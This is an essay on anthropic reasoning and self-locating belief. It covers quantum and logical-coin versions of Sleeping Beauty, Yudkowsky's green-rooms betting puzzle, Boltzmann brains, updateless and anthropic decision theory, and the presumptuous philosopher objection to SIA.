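In quantum mechanics, each branch has a number called its amplitude, and the branch's weight is the square of the amplitude's size. According to the Born rule, which experiments confirm, the probability of a result is the total weight of the branches in which it occurs. A fair quantum coin toss has two branches, each with a weight of 1/2.

In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2014) try to derive the Born rule from a principle about rational credence, which they call epistemic separability. It applies to a person who knows what the universe is like but not which of several places in it she occupies. Her credences must depend only on the state of those places, not on their surroundings. When she wonders what a detector shows, for example, she can ignore changes to the rest of the universe.

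Suppose a quantum coin controls two screens, and Beauty has not looked at either. The first screen shows the result, and the second shows a heart for heads and a diamond for tails. Compare this with a universe where someone has wired the second screen the other way round, so that it shows a heart for tails.

1. The rewiring does not affect the first screen, so her credence in tails must be the same in both universes.
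2. In both universes, half of the weight goes to a heart and half to a diamond. If she considers only the second screen, her credence in a heart must also be the same in both.
3. In the first universe, the heart is in the heads branch. In the second, it is in the tails branch.
4. Her credence in heads in the first universe therefore equals her credence in tails in the second, which equals her credence in tails in the first. Heads and tails each get 1/2.

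Step 2 works because the branches have equal weights. Sebens and Carroll extend the argument to unequal weights by using more screens to divide the heavier branch into equal parts.

By the same argument, Beauty should give equal credence to heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday, but she may also be in a third situation, tails-and-Tuesday. To compare the two tails wakings, Sebens and Carroll strengthen the principle so that location in space and time is irrelevant too. If Beauty is in exactly the same physical state at both wakings, exchanging them changes nothing, so they deserve equal credence. All three situations therefore get 1/3.

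The resulting rule is to give every waking the full weight of its branch and then divide by the total:

| Waking | Weight with one quantum coin | Credence | Weight with a second quantum coin after tails | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A second quantum coin splits the tails branch into two branches with half the weight each, but a drug that erases memories does not split it. If the rule is right, this is the difference between days and branches that Lewis could not find. Carroll, in *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse*, calls Sleeping Beauty a rare problem that is easier in its quantum version than in its classical one.

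A halfer can still resist the comparison between the two Mondays. It assumes that the Tuesday waking, which exists only in the tails branch, has no bearing on the credence of the Monday waking there. Halfers think it does, because the two tails wakings split the credence of their branch, while the single heads waking gets all the credence of its branch. Sebens and Carroll call their principle well motivated but do not consider it beyond doubt.

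Gao (2026), in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Exist in a Branching Universe?*, makes the more basic objection that no one can be unsure which branch she is in. He argues that an observer belongs to a branch only if her physical state records the result. If her beliefs can draw on that record, she knows the result, and if they can't, the uncertain part of her belongs to neither branch. This seems to demand too much of an observer, because people in two identical rooms have no record in their heads of which room they are in, yet each is in one of them.

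The separability principle governs only how a person divides her credence among places in a given universe, so it does not settle her credence in heads or tails when the coin is logical. It requires her to treat Monday and Tuesday alike if the digit is odd, but gives her no way to compare a universe in which the digit is odd with a supposed one in which it is even. Sebens and Carroll's argument thus supports 1/3 for the quantum coin but no particular credence about the digit.

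### One half for every coin

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, argues that the answer is 1/2 for both quantum and classical coins. In the quantum case, Zhang mainly disputes a calculation by Berry Groisman, Na'ama Hallakoun and Lev Vaidman, who give equal weights to four situations: heads and tails on Monday, when Beauty is awake either way, and heads and tails on Tuesday, when she is asleep if the coin landed heads. On waking, she rules out heads-and-Tuesday and gives 1/3 to each of the others. Zhang objects that the weights already add up to 1 for the two worlds that the toss produces, so it is a mistake to rescale them after ruling out a situation. On Zhang's view, Beauty's answer should be the probability of the heads world, which is 1/2.

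Zhang is right that the Born rule gives weights to branches. But Beauty wants to know which waking she is in, and the Born rule does not determine whether two wakings in a branch share its weight or each have all of it. Zhang's calculation assumes that they share it, but halfers and thirders disagree about whether they do.

For the classical coin, Zhang replies to the usual arguments for 1/3. One of these arguments relies on the proportion of wakings that follow heads, which Zhang compares to the winnings in a game that pays $1 for heads and $2 for tails. After 100 tosses, about a third of the winnings have come from heads, but nobody would conclude that heads has a probability of 1/3. However, the comparison leaves out Beauty's uncertainty about which waking she is in, which has no counterpart in the game.

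Zhang also compares thirders to the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who thought that the chance of getting at least one head in two tosses was 2/3. He reasoned that the game would stop if the first toss landed heads, leaving three possible results: heads, tails then heads, and tails then tails. He counted them as equally likely, but the first has a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. Thirders can reply that only one of d'Alembert's three results ever happens, whereas both tails wakings happen if Beauty's coin lands tails. Papineau and Durà-Vilà answered Lewis in the same way.

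Elga's argument for 1/3 relies on the claim that the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. Zhang replies that this would change what Beauty learns when someone tells her it is Monday, because she would also learn that the coin was still untossed. In the original experiment she doesn't learn this, and her credence in heads should rise to 2/3. Wilson points out that a halfer who accepts this reply has to say that Beauty should answer 1/2 if the toss is on Sunday night and 1/3 if it is on Monday night, even though the schedule of wakings is the same.

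Zhang also replies to an argument based on the philosopher Michael Titelbaum's version of the problem, in which a friend rolls a die to decide on which day Beauty sees a red paper and on which day a blue one. Zhang accepts that her credence in heads should be 1/3 after she sees either colour, but insists on 1/2 before she looks, because the two colours are not exclusive and she sees both if the coin lands tails. But she sees only one of them at any waking, so the reply has the strange consequence that she keeps her credence at 1/2 while knowing that it is about to move to 1/3. Conitzer (2016), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, attacks the general rule behind this, which is to update beliefs about the world using only the part of the evidence that concerns the world. He argues that the rule produces an extreme violation of the reflection principle, according to which a person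 who knows what credence she will soon have should adopt it now.

Other halfers avoid the problem. Bradley, in *Confirmation in a Branching World* (2011), treats whatever Beauty sees as a random sample from her wakings. She is then as likely to see red at this waking if the coin landed tails as if it landed heads, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

### Chance and ignorance

Wilson himself proposes that the answer depends on whether the coin's result is a matter of chance. He relies on David Lewis's principal principle, under which a person who knows the objective chance of an event should adopt it as her credence unless she has information about how the event turned out. On Sunday, Beauty knows that the coin is fair and has no such information, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. When she wakes, it might be Tuesday, and if it is, her being awake shows that the coin landed tails.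 She can therefore no longer be sure that she lacks information about the result, and the principle stops requiring 1/2. If she learns that it is Monday, the principle applies again and her credence in heads should be 1/2. Working backwards from that value, as Elga did, gives a credence of 1/3 on waking.

Wilson then replaces the coin with a mathematical claim. Suppose that Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in Fermat's last theorem, and that the researchers will wake her once if it is true and twice if it is false. Two of the best-known arguments for 1/3 no longer work:

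- The argument from repetition fails because the theorem cannot be true in some runs of the experiment and false in others. All of the wakings would follow the same answer.
- Elga's argument fails because a mathematical claim has a chance of 0 or 1. Matching her credence to the chance would require Beauty to know the answer.

She could then raise her credence in the theorem to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, so an answer of 1/2 on waking is not ruled out. Wilson concludes only that the two problems may have different answers. Unlike the branch-counting view, his proposal would give 1/3 for an ordinary coin even if there is just one world, because the coin would still have an objective chance.

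Wilson holds this view partly to protect the testing of scientific theories. Suppose someone is undecided between many-worlds and a rival theory with a single world. After ten measurements with two possible results each, many-worlds implies 1,024 observers where the rival implies one. If she favoured theories in proportion to their number of observers, she would become almost certain of many-worlds without looking at any results. Wilson says she should not favour theories this way, because no chance process decided which theory is true. He contrasts this with an imaginary theory in which God tosses a coin after each measurement to decide whether to create a second branch. Someone certain of that theory should favour two branches after a measurement, for the same reason that Beauty favours tails.

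Bradley (2015), in a reply also called *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, rejects the distinction. In his example, Beauty wakes once if the number of stars visible on Monday night is odd and twice if it is even. He points out that most arguments for 1/3 still apply when no chance is involved, so Wilson would have to reject all of them except Elga's. He also finds it intuitive that the answer should be the same whether or not chance is involved.

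An argument by the philosopher Cian Dorr supports Bradley's first point. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on both days, however the coin lands. After tails, she forgets Monday completely. After heads, they use a weaker drug, and her memories of Monday return a minute after she wakes on Tuesday. During the first minute of any waking, she should give probability 1/4 to each combination of result and day. If the minute passes and no memories return, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday and should give 1/3 to each of the other three. Dorr then shortens the minute until the case is almost the original one, and argues that such a short delay cannot matter.

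Dorr's argument doesn't depend on chance or repetition. If the researchers choose the drug by whether a digit is odd or even, Beauty still starts with four equal credences and ends with three. Bradley and other halfers reject the last step, because in the original experiment she can never notice that memories have failed to return. But anyone who accepts the argument for a coin should accept it equally for a digit.

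In a master's thesis, *Everettian Illusion of Probability and its Implications for Doomsday and Sleeping Beauty*, Widstam (2020) tries to give the distinction a firmer basis. He assumes that many-worlds is true and distinguishes branching from ignorance, where Wilson distinguishes chance from ignorance. If a quantum coin produces two branches, all three wakings are actual, and Beauty should answer 1/3 even under SSA. If she is instead ignorant of a fact such as the number of visible stars, only one or two wakings are actual, and SSA gives 1/2. This is the same conciliatory view, based on SSA.

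Widstam answers Bradley by rejecting the other arguments for 1/3, including Dorr's, and by suggesting that philosophers share his intuition because they assume there is only one world. On this account, the long dispute about Beauty arose because people had not noticed that the kind of coin mattered. This is hard to believe, because Zhang answers 1/2 for an explicitly quantum coin and a supporter of SIA answers 1/3 for an explicitly mathematical digit. They would still disagree after agreeing on the kind of coin. Widstam also assumes SSA in cases of ignorance, which a supporter of SIA denies.

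### A new digit for every run

If the researchers repeat the experiment 1,000 times with the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi, either every run has one waking or every run has two. They could instead move to the next digit after each run. If pi's digits are as irregular there as elsewhere, about half of those used will be even, and about a third of the wakings will happen in one-waking runs, as with a coin.

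Wilson expects a version with different questions to behave like the coin, because some chance process would probably select the questions. Here the positions follow a simple rule instead of a chance process, and the count comes out the same way.

Beauty does not know which run she is in, so even a halfer who uses SSA has to move towards 1/3. With two runs, the probability that both digits are even is 1/4, and then every waking follows an even digit. The probability that one is even and one is odd is 1/2, and then one waking in three does. Her credence that the present run's digit is even is therefore 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 5/12. With three runs it is 0.3875, and with many it approaches 1/3. Widstam uses the equivalent result for coins to argue that repetition cannot settle what she should think in a single run, because halfers and thirders agree about the long run.

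The calculation also shows that Beauty can still count wakings when the coin is mathematical. In a single run, the parity of the digit is the same at every waking. Over many runs, each with its own digit, "the digit for this run is even" is true at some of her wakings and false at others, so she is uncertain about her location as well as about mathematics.

### A digit chosen by a quantum device

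Suppose that many-worlds is true and that a quantum device selects one of a million positions in pi whose digits nobody has computed. The digit at that position determines whether Beauty wakes once or twice. The device selects each position in some branch, so Beauty wakes once in about half of the branches and twice in the rest. If she doesn't know the position, the setup is in effect a quantum coin, and on the branch-counting view she should answer 1/3.

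Now suppose the researchers tell her the position whenever she wakes. There are about 1.5 million wakings across all the branches. The researchers announce a given position at one of these wakings if its digit is even and at two if it is odd. She is therefore twice as likely to hear that position if its digit is odd, and her credence that the digit is even remains 1/3.

If the researchers had picked the same position themselves, the view would give her 1/2. In both experiments she knows the position, cannot compute the digit, and will wake once if it is even and twice if it is odd. The only difference is what happens to other Beautys in branches where the device selected other positions. It is hard to see why those Beautys should affect her opinion about the digit at this position.

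A supporter of the view could say that she should ignore those other branches once she knows the position. Her credence would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever position she heard, and she would know this in advance. The same kind of predictable change was a problem for Zhang's account of the coloured papers.

### A coin of unknown kind

Finally, suppose that Beauty is certain of many-worlds but does not know which kind of coin the researchers used. She gives a credence of 1/2 to a quantum coin and 1/2 to a logical one. If the right answer depends on the kind of coin, she divides each half separately:

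| Situation | Quantum coin | Logical coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/6 | 1/8 |

Her credence in heads is 1/6 + 1/4, or 5/12, which is halfway between 1/3 and 1/2. More generally, if her credence that the coin has two actual outcomes is *q*, her credence in heads is *q*/3 + (1 − *q*)/2, or 1/2 − *q*/6.

The same formula applies if she knows that the coin is quantum but is unsure about many-worlds. With a credence of 0.4 in many-worlds, she should answer 0.4/3 + 0.6/2, or about 0.43. On Widstam's account, then, an exact answer to the quantum version requires a position on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. On Wilson's account, the answer is 1/3 in any case, because a quantum coin is chancy whether or not both outcomes occur.

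Suppose someone tells Beauty that the coin landed heads. By the figures in the table, her credence that it was quantum falls from 1/2 to (1/6) ÷ (5/12), or 2/5. If she learns instead that it landed tails, her credence rises to 4/7. Yet both kinds of coin are fair, so learning how the coin landed should apparently not help her work out which kind it was. Even learning that it is Monday lowers her credence slightly, from 1/2 to 8/17, although the researchers were certain to wake her on Monday whichever coin they used.

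Someone who answers 1/2 for both coins avoids these shifts, as does someone who answers 1/3 for both and weights each waking by its branch's weight. Their credence that the coin was quantum stays at 1/2 whether they learn that it landed heads, that it landed tails, or that today is Monday.

The shifts are consistent. If Beauty should expect heads less often with a quantum coin than with a logical one, then by Bayes' rule heads is evidence that the coin is logical. But a supporter of the view has to accept that Beauty can learn something about the coin's kind from a single result, even though a physicist watching the tosses from outside the experiment could not, because the physicist would see heads half the time with either coin.

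## Can the colour of your room tell you a digit of pi?

Sleeping Beauty reports a credence but never has to act on it. In 2009 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described a similar experiment that includes a bet. The bet looks good to everyone who is offered it, but before the experiment the same people would have wanted to refuse it. Yudkowsky took this as an argument that people should not change their credences when they learn where they are, though he was uneasy about the implications.

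### Green rooms and red rooms

The experiment uses a binary digit of pi that the subject has never looked up. Yudkowsky suggests the 256th. A 1 counts as heads and a 0 as tails. While the subject sleeps, the experimenters make twenty copies of her. If the digit is heads, eighteen copies wake in green rooms and two in red rooms. If it is tails, two wake in green rooms and eighteen in red. The subject knows all this in advance. One of the copies now wakes and sees green walls.

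Her credence in heads was 1/2 before the experiment. A copy has an 18 in 20 chance of waking in a green room if the digit is heads, and a 2 in 20 chance if it is tails. By Bayes' rule, her credence in heads becomes (1/2 × 18/20) ÷ (1/2 × 18/20 + 1/2 × 2/20), or 9/10. SIA gives this answer, and so does SSA with all the copies in the reference class, because there are twenty copies whatever the digit is. To stay at 1/2, she would need a reference class containing only copies who see green. She could then infer from her green walls only that at least one copy sees green, which she already knew.

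The experimenters ask every copy in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. They do this only if every copy they ask says yes. The copies care about one another and want the highest total. If the digit counts as heads, the total is 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = +$12. If it counts as tails, the total is 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52.

A copy who sees green and assumes the others will answer as she does calculates the expected value of "yes" as 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52, or +$5.60. Before the experiment, the subject calculates the expected value of saying yes in green rooms as 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52, or −$20. She therefore wants her copies to refuse, but knows that those who are asked will want to accept. If she could alter herself in advance so that her copies kept their credence at 1/2, she would have a reason to do so.

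Yudkowsky first suspected that he had double-counted the green-room copies' gains, since the digit affects both how many copies gain and how likely each is to see green. So he replaced the dollars with paperclips and supposed that the copies care only about how many paperclips exist. A unanimous yes creates one paperclip if the digit is heads and destroys three if it is tails. The expected value of saying yes is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 paperclips when calculated after waking, but 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 paperclip when calculated beforehand.

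Using paperclips instead of dollars also rules out selfishness as the reason the copies change their minds. In the dollar version, a selfish copy in a green room would say yes whatever the digit was, because she gains $1 and only the copies in red rooms pay. She would disagree with her earlier self because her goal had changed. Copies who care only about paperclips still change their minds, even though their goal stays the same.

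### Chance brains

A copy could avoid the conflict by keeping her credence at 1/2. Yudkowsky found this hard to accept, and explained why in a companion argument with more extreme numbers. One value of the digit puts a billion copies in green rooms and one in a red room, and the other value does the reverse. A copy who wakes in a red room and refuses to update will say that somebody was going to wake in a red room either way, so the colour is no evidence about the digit.

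The same reply would undermine much of what people believe about the universe. Nineteenth-century physicists wondered why the universe seemed to have begun in such an orderly state. Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole is disordered and that our region is a chance fluctuation, which is bound to occur somewhere given enough time. But small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones. For every region as large as the visible universe that became orderly by chance, there would be an enormous number of single brains that formed by chance and dissolved a moment later. These are now called Boltzmann brains, and some of them would have exactly your current experiences and apparent memories.

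Most Boltzmann brains, however, would have chaotic experiences, like television static, so people whose experiences are orderly have a reason to reject the chance theory. Suppose someone starts with odds of 99 to 1 in its favour, and that on this theory only one observer in a trillion has orderly experiences. If nearly all observers have them on the rival theory, her orderly experience cuts the odds to about 1 to 10 billion.

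This calculation treats her as a random member of the observers each theory describes. If she refuses to reason that way, she has to say that somebody would have had her experience on either theory, so the odds stay at 99 to 1. Later observations would not help. She should expect to dissolve in the next instant, but if she didn't, she could say that some brain was bound to last a little longer.

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal discusses this difficulty as the problem of freak observers. He notes that it might seem to force anyone who gives any weight to evidence to accept SSA. His alternative is to condition on everything a person knows apart from her location, so that her evidence is that somebody exists with exactly her memories. This works if the universe is small enough that such a person might never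 have existed. If it is so large that every possible experience occurs somewhere, someone with her memories is certain to exist, and the difficulty returns.

Yudkowsky's argument makes refusing to update look hard to defend, especially if updating does not cause the conflict over the bet. It does not prove that the colour of a room is evidence about a digit, because someone might reject the chance theory for another reason, such as that the theory would leave her no grounds for trusting the physics that led her to it.

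### Marbles instead of copies

A commenter called Psy-Kosh asked why Yudkowsky's problem needed copies. In Psy-Kosh's version, twenty ordinary people agree on a strategy beforehand. There are two buckets, one with eighteen green marbles and two red, the other with two green and eighteen red. The experimenters use a logical coin to choose a bucket, and each person draws a marble from it and looks at it privately, until the bucket is empty. Everyone with a green marble then gets the question about the $1 and the $3, and the exchange goes ahead only if they all say yes. Yudkowsky agreed that the two problems looked equivalent.

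The arithmetic is the same, but here the 9/10 is hard to dispute. If Alice is one of the twenty, "Alice draws a green marble" is an ordinary event, with a probability of 18/20 for one bucket and 2/20 for the other. She knows exactly who and where she is. Replacing the digit with an ordinary coin gives the same figures.

Suppose the experimenters use an ordinary coin and run the game 1,000 times, and everyone with a green marble says yes. About 500 runs land heads and gain $12 each, or $6,000 in total. The other 500 lose $52 each, or $26,000 in total. The group loses $20,000 overall, or $20 a run. People draw 10,000 green marbles across these runs, 9,000 of them in runs that landed heads. Each person with a green marble is therefore right to be 90 per cent confident of heads, but the group still loses money when they all say yes.

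Twenty strangers with a coin and a bucket of marbles face the same conflict, though they are uncertain about neither a mathematical fact nor their location. The conflict therefore cannot come from confusing the two. Burock makes a related point about SSA in *Antropocentric Bias*, arguing that the same reasoning about random samples applies to inanimate objects, so observers are not essential to it.

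### Is the credence wrong?

Someone could accept 9/10 for the marbles and still insist on 1/2 for the rooms, because Alice can ask before the draw how likely she is to get a green marble, whereas the subject cannot pick out one future copy before the copying and ask the same about her. This position is consistent, but it does not explain the conflict, because it leaves the marble case unsolved.

Counting only the fact that somebody is having exactly this experience does not reliably prevent the conflict in the rooms either. Suppose the experimenters number the rooms from 1 to 20 and assign the colours by lot, and a copy wakes to green walls and the number 7. Room 7 had 18 chances in 20 of being green if the digit was heads and only 2 in 20 if it was tails, so she must now raise her probability of heads to 9/10. She would have done the same whichever number she had read. The number has no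 bearing on the bet, so she can expect the copies in the other green rooms to answer as she does, and "yes" is again worth +$5.60 to her.

Other readers of Yudkowsky's case suspected that the conflict came from using a logical coin. With a quantum coin, if many-worlds is true, there are forty copies, twenty in each branch. If a copy in a green room says yes, so do the green-room copies in the other branch. One branch gains $12 and the other loses $52, and the two have equal weight. If she cares about both branches, she still values "yes" at −$20 after seeing green, so there is no conflict. With a digit of pi, the copies who would have existed under the other value do not exist and could not have existed, which makes their losses easier to dismiss.

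The difference is in whose losses are real, and it may affect what she ought to care about. But the logical coin doesn't cause the problem, because the same is true of an ordinary coin in a single world, as it was with Sleeping Beauty.

### Who decides?

The figure of +$5.60 combines one person's credence with the result for the whole group. This calculation would be right if her answer alone decided the outcome. Suppose the experimenters pick one of the twenty players by lot before the draw, and will ask only her, and only if her marble is green. The policy of saying yes is then worth (1/2 × 18/20 × $12) − (1/2 × 2/20 × $52), or +$2.80 a run. If she draws green and is asked, saying yes is worth +$5.60, so she wants to accept both before the draw and when she is asked. The same holds if the experimenters pick one of twenty rooms and use a digit of pi.

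| Version | Value of "yes" beforehand | Value of "yes" after seeing green |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and a digit, everyone with green answers | −$20 | +$5.60 |
| Marbles and a digit, everyone with green answers | −$20 | +$5.60 |
| Marbles and an ordinary coin, everyone with green answers | −$20 | +$5.60 |
| Copies and a digit, one room picked by lot | +$2.80 | +$5.60 |

The conflict remains without the copies and the mathematics, but it disappears if we change who answers. When everyone with a green marble answers, eighteen people each count the $12 gain in a heads run, while only two each count the $52 loss in a tails run. The total they count averages (1/2 × 18 × $12) − (1/2 × 2 × $52) = $56 per run. An average run has ten green marbles, so this comes to $5.60 per green marble. But each run pays out only once, so the real average is −$20 per run.

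Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that a copy should claim only a share of the responsibility for a joint decision. If the digit is heads, she is one of eighteen people responsible for the gain, and if it is tails, she is one of two responsible for the loss. Answering "yes" is then worth 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2, or −$2, and in the paperclip version −0.1 paperclips. Each is one tenth of the value calculated before the experiment, so she now agrees with her earlier self. Yudkowsky at first disliked the idea but did not rule it out.

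Dividing responsibility gives the wrong answer when the others have already made up their minds. Suppose that nineteen players will say yes whenever they have a green marble, and only Alice is still deciding. The group loses $20 per run on average if she also says yes, and $22.80 if she says no, because she can block the exchange only when her marble is green, which happens mostly in runs where the exchange would have made money. She should therefore say yes, although dividing responsibility would lead her to say no.

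Another proposal, from Ape in the coat's *Anthropical paradoxes are paradoxes of probability theory* (2023), is to use a different probability for each bet. Ape in the coat distinguishes "I see green" from "somebody sees green". Only the first is evidence about the coin, because somebody was certain to see green however it landed. Somebody with a green marble will always be there to answer for the group, so Ape in the coat judges the group's bet by the second statement and uses a probability of 1/2. But if each player bets privately, winning $10 for guessing the coin correctly and losing $10 for guessing wrongly, a player with a green marble should guess heads and can expect to win $8.

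Neal objected to this in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* (2023), because it lets one person hold two probabilities for the same coin. Ape in the coat correctly replied that the two events are different, but a person who knows both occurred should use all her evidence, which makes her credence in heads 9/10. Ape in the coat is still right that this credence does not determine the value of the group's bet.

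Neal himself traces the conflict to treating one person's choice as though it were everyone's. A player with a green marble can stop the exchange, but she cannot make it happen. Suppose each of the others would say yes with probability *p*, independently. In dollars, her own "yes" is then worth

10.8*p*<sup>17</sup> − 5.2*p*.

The first term is the gain if the coin landed heads, when seventeen others must agree, and the second is the loss if it landed tails, when only one other must. The value is +$5.60 if *p* is 1 and about −$2.88 if *p* is 0.9, and it is positive only when *p* is above about 0.955. If the players agreed beforehand to refuse and she trusts them, *p* is 0 and her "yes" is worth nothing, so she has no reason to break the agreement even if she believes the coin probably landed heads.

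That is enough for people who have made an agreement. But the researcher Jessica Taylor, commenting on Ape in the coat's article, pointed out that universal acceptance is stable too. If everyone expects everyone else to say yes, then "yes" is each person's best answer, and together they lose $20 a run. Accepting is still best even if they expect the others to slip occasionally and say yes only 99 per cent of the time. Neal's analysis therefore shows that refusing is consistent with a credence of 9/10, but it does not explain why players should settle on refusal.

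Neal also doubts that everyone should act alike. If the payments are reversed, so that the group wins $3 for each red marble and loses $1 for each green one, always saying yes earns an average of $20 a run. The players can average $21.09 if each person with a green marble says yes with a probability of about 0.955. When two people have green marbles, the exchange makes money, and both say yes about 91 per cent of the time. When eighteen have them, it loses money, but all eighteen say yes only 44 per cent of the time, so the group often avoids the loss.

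Ape in the coat objected that this was a different problem. Yudkowsky had suggested a $50 penalty for conflicting answers, which would spoil the strategy. Neal replied that the penalty was optional, and that in the original problem it only makes "yes" less attractive to someone who expects the others to refuse. However, his strategy needs players who can randomise separately, which identical copies running the same deterministic reasoning could not do.

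### Choosing a policy

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai invented, gives copies a way to settle on refusal even if they never made an agreement. According to the Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the best agent is the one with the best policy, as judged by its prior beliefs. A policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. In the green-room case, it only has to specify an answer for someone who sees green:

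- "Yes" is worth 1/2 × $12 + 1/2 × (−$52), or −$20.
- "No" is worth $0 whatever the digit is.

A copy who wakes in a green room therefore says no, as her earlier self wanted. She doesn't need to decide whether her credence in heads is now 1/2 or 9/10, because the calculation uses only the original 1/2. By the same method, she would guess heads in a private bet on the digit, because if copies guess heads in green rooms and tails in red ones, eighteen of the twenty are right whatever the digit is.

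Supporters of the theory can also answer the argument about Boltzmann brains. An updateless agent chooses one policy for everyone who has her experiences, including any Boltzmann brains. A brain that is about to dissolve can achieve almost nothing, so she should choose the policy that works best for the people who will last. This explains why she should plan for tomorrow but not why she should expect to see it, which Yudkowsky also wanted explained.

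In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) develops a version of the same approach that assigns no credences to locations. It relies on linkings, which are restrictions on the combinations of choices that several agents could make. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. For example, two identical copies who believe they will answer alike will do so. If they believe they will give opposite answers, they will still reason identically and answer alike, so that linking is not self-confirming.

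An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. She then chooses the action with the highest expected value, given that linking and the probabilities an outside observer would assign to each world. In the green rooms, the linking is that all the copies who see green will give the same answer, and an outside observer who does not know the digit assigns 1/2 to heads. The expected values are again −$20 for "yes" and $0 for "no".

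Armstrong applies the theory to Sleeping Beauty by offering her, at each waking, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If it did, she will buy two coupons or none, because she will make the same choice on both days. At a price of £*x*, a Beauty who wants the largest total values the policy of buying at 1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*), or 1 − 3*x*/2, so she should pay up to two-thirds of a pound, as a thirder would. A Beauty who cares about the average result of her wakings values it at 1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*), or 1/2 − *x*, so she should pay only up to 50p, as a halfer would. Both calculations give tails a probability of 1/2. In the green rooms, maximising the total and maximising the average always lead to the same choice, because there are always twenty copies.

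According to Armstrong, we therefore cannot work out an agent's credences from her choices alone. A causal decision theorist considers only what her action causes, while an evidential decision theorist also considers what it indicates, including how similar agents will choose. Armstrong notes that a causal theorist who uses SIA will generally make the same choices as an evidential theorist who uses SSA. He concludes that probability is the wrong tool for questions about location. The green rooms don't require so strong a conclusion, since a copy who wants to know the digit, not just how to vote, can still have a credence of 9/10.

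### Updating anyway

The conflict is sharpest for someone who uses both evidential decision theory and SIA. She moves to 9/10 on seeing green and also treats the other copies' answers as going with her own. Critics say that this combination counts the same evidence twice. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, argues that it is defensible. (EDT is evidential decision theory.)

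One objection is that a bookmaker can guarantee that such a person loses money. In a version of the example that DiGiovanni discusses, Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that pays $17 if the coin lands heads and costs $14 if it lands tails, which is worth +$1.50 to her. At each waking she can take a second bet, which costs $19 if the coin landed heads and pays $6 if it landed tails. Her credence in heads is then 1/3, and she expects to make the same choice on both days, so she values the second bet at 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12, or about +$1.67. But if she takes every bet, she loses $2 whether the coin lands heads ($17 − $19) or tails (−$14 + $12).

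DiGiovanni replies that it matters whether Beauty can bind herself on Sunday. If she can, then under evidential decision theory itself she should commit to refusing the second bet. If she can't, she has to choose when she wakes, with the evidence she has then, and her choice is not irrational just because an earlier plan would have been better. Two people can each act reasonably and together produce a result that is bad for both, and DiGiovanni thinks the same can be true of one person at different times.

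DiGiovanni also objects to letting a theory of choice determine what people believe. If evidential decision theory forbids updating on location and causal decision theory permits it, someone who is unsure which theory is right would have to adjust her belief about a digit to match her uncertainty about how to choose. Whether updating causes trouble can also depend on whether she cares about her copies, and it would be strange if her altruism affected how confident she should be that the digit is 1. Refusing to update doesn't always protect her from a guaranteed loss either, since Conitzer has described a case in which people who barely update can still accept a set of bets that guarantees one.

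These replies are persuasive as a defence of the credence, but less so as a defence of the choice. If the copies in the green rooms had no chance to commit themselves, DiGiovanni's position implies that they should all say yes, at an average cost of $20. A copy would know, while saying yes, that people who reason as she does lose money by it. She could keep her credence of 9/10 and still avoid this by choosing her answer as part of a policy. DiGiovanni has no argument that valuing policies in this way is wrong, but does not think rationality requires it.

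The combination also seems to let people improve their prospects by copying themselves. Suppose a woman wants to give as much as possible to charity. She can donate $10 now or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $100. If the ticket wins, she can cheaply make 1,000 copies of herself, who won't yet know the result. By SIA, her credence that she has won, once any copying is over, should be (0.01 × 1,001) ÷ (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1), or 91 per cent. If she uses that credence to judge the plan, she will expect the ticket to raise $91, although on average it raises only $1. DiGiovanni agrees that such results are counterintuitive, but regards them as similar to the odd results evidential decision theory already gives in cases without copies.

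## Can your existence be evidence about a fact that is the same everywhere?

SIA and SSA gave the same answer about the green rooms, where the number of copies was fixed. They give different answers when the unknown fact also determines how many observers exist. In the best-known example, that fact is a law of physics.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, imagine that by 2100 physicists have narrowed the candidates for a final theory to two, T1 and T2, and have no reason to favour either. If T1 is true, the universe contains 10<sup>24</sup> observers. If T2 is true, it contains 10<sup>36</sup>. A simple experiment would show which theory is true, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists they don't need to run it.

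He starts with even odds and multiplies each theory's probability by the number of observers it predicts. His odds in favour of T2 are therefore 10<sup>36</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>, or a trillion to one. Suppose the physicists run the experiment anyway and it favours T1, with a one-in-a-million chance that the result is misleading. His odds on T2 fall only to a million to one. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this as close to a refutation of SIA.

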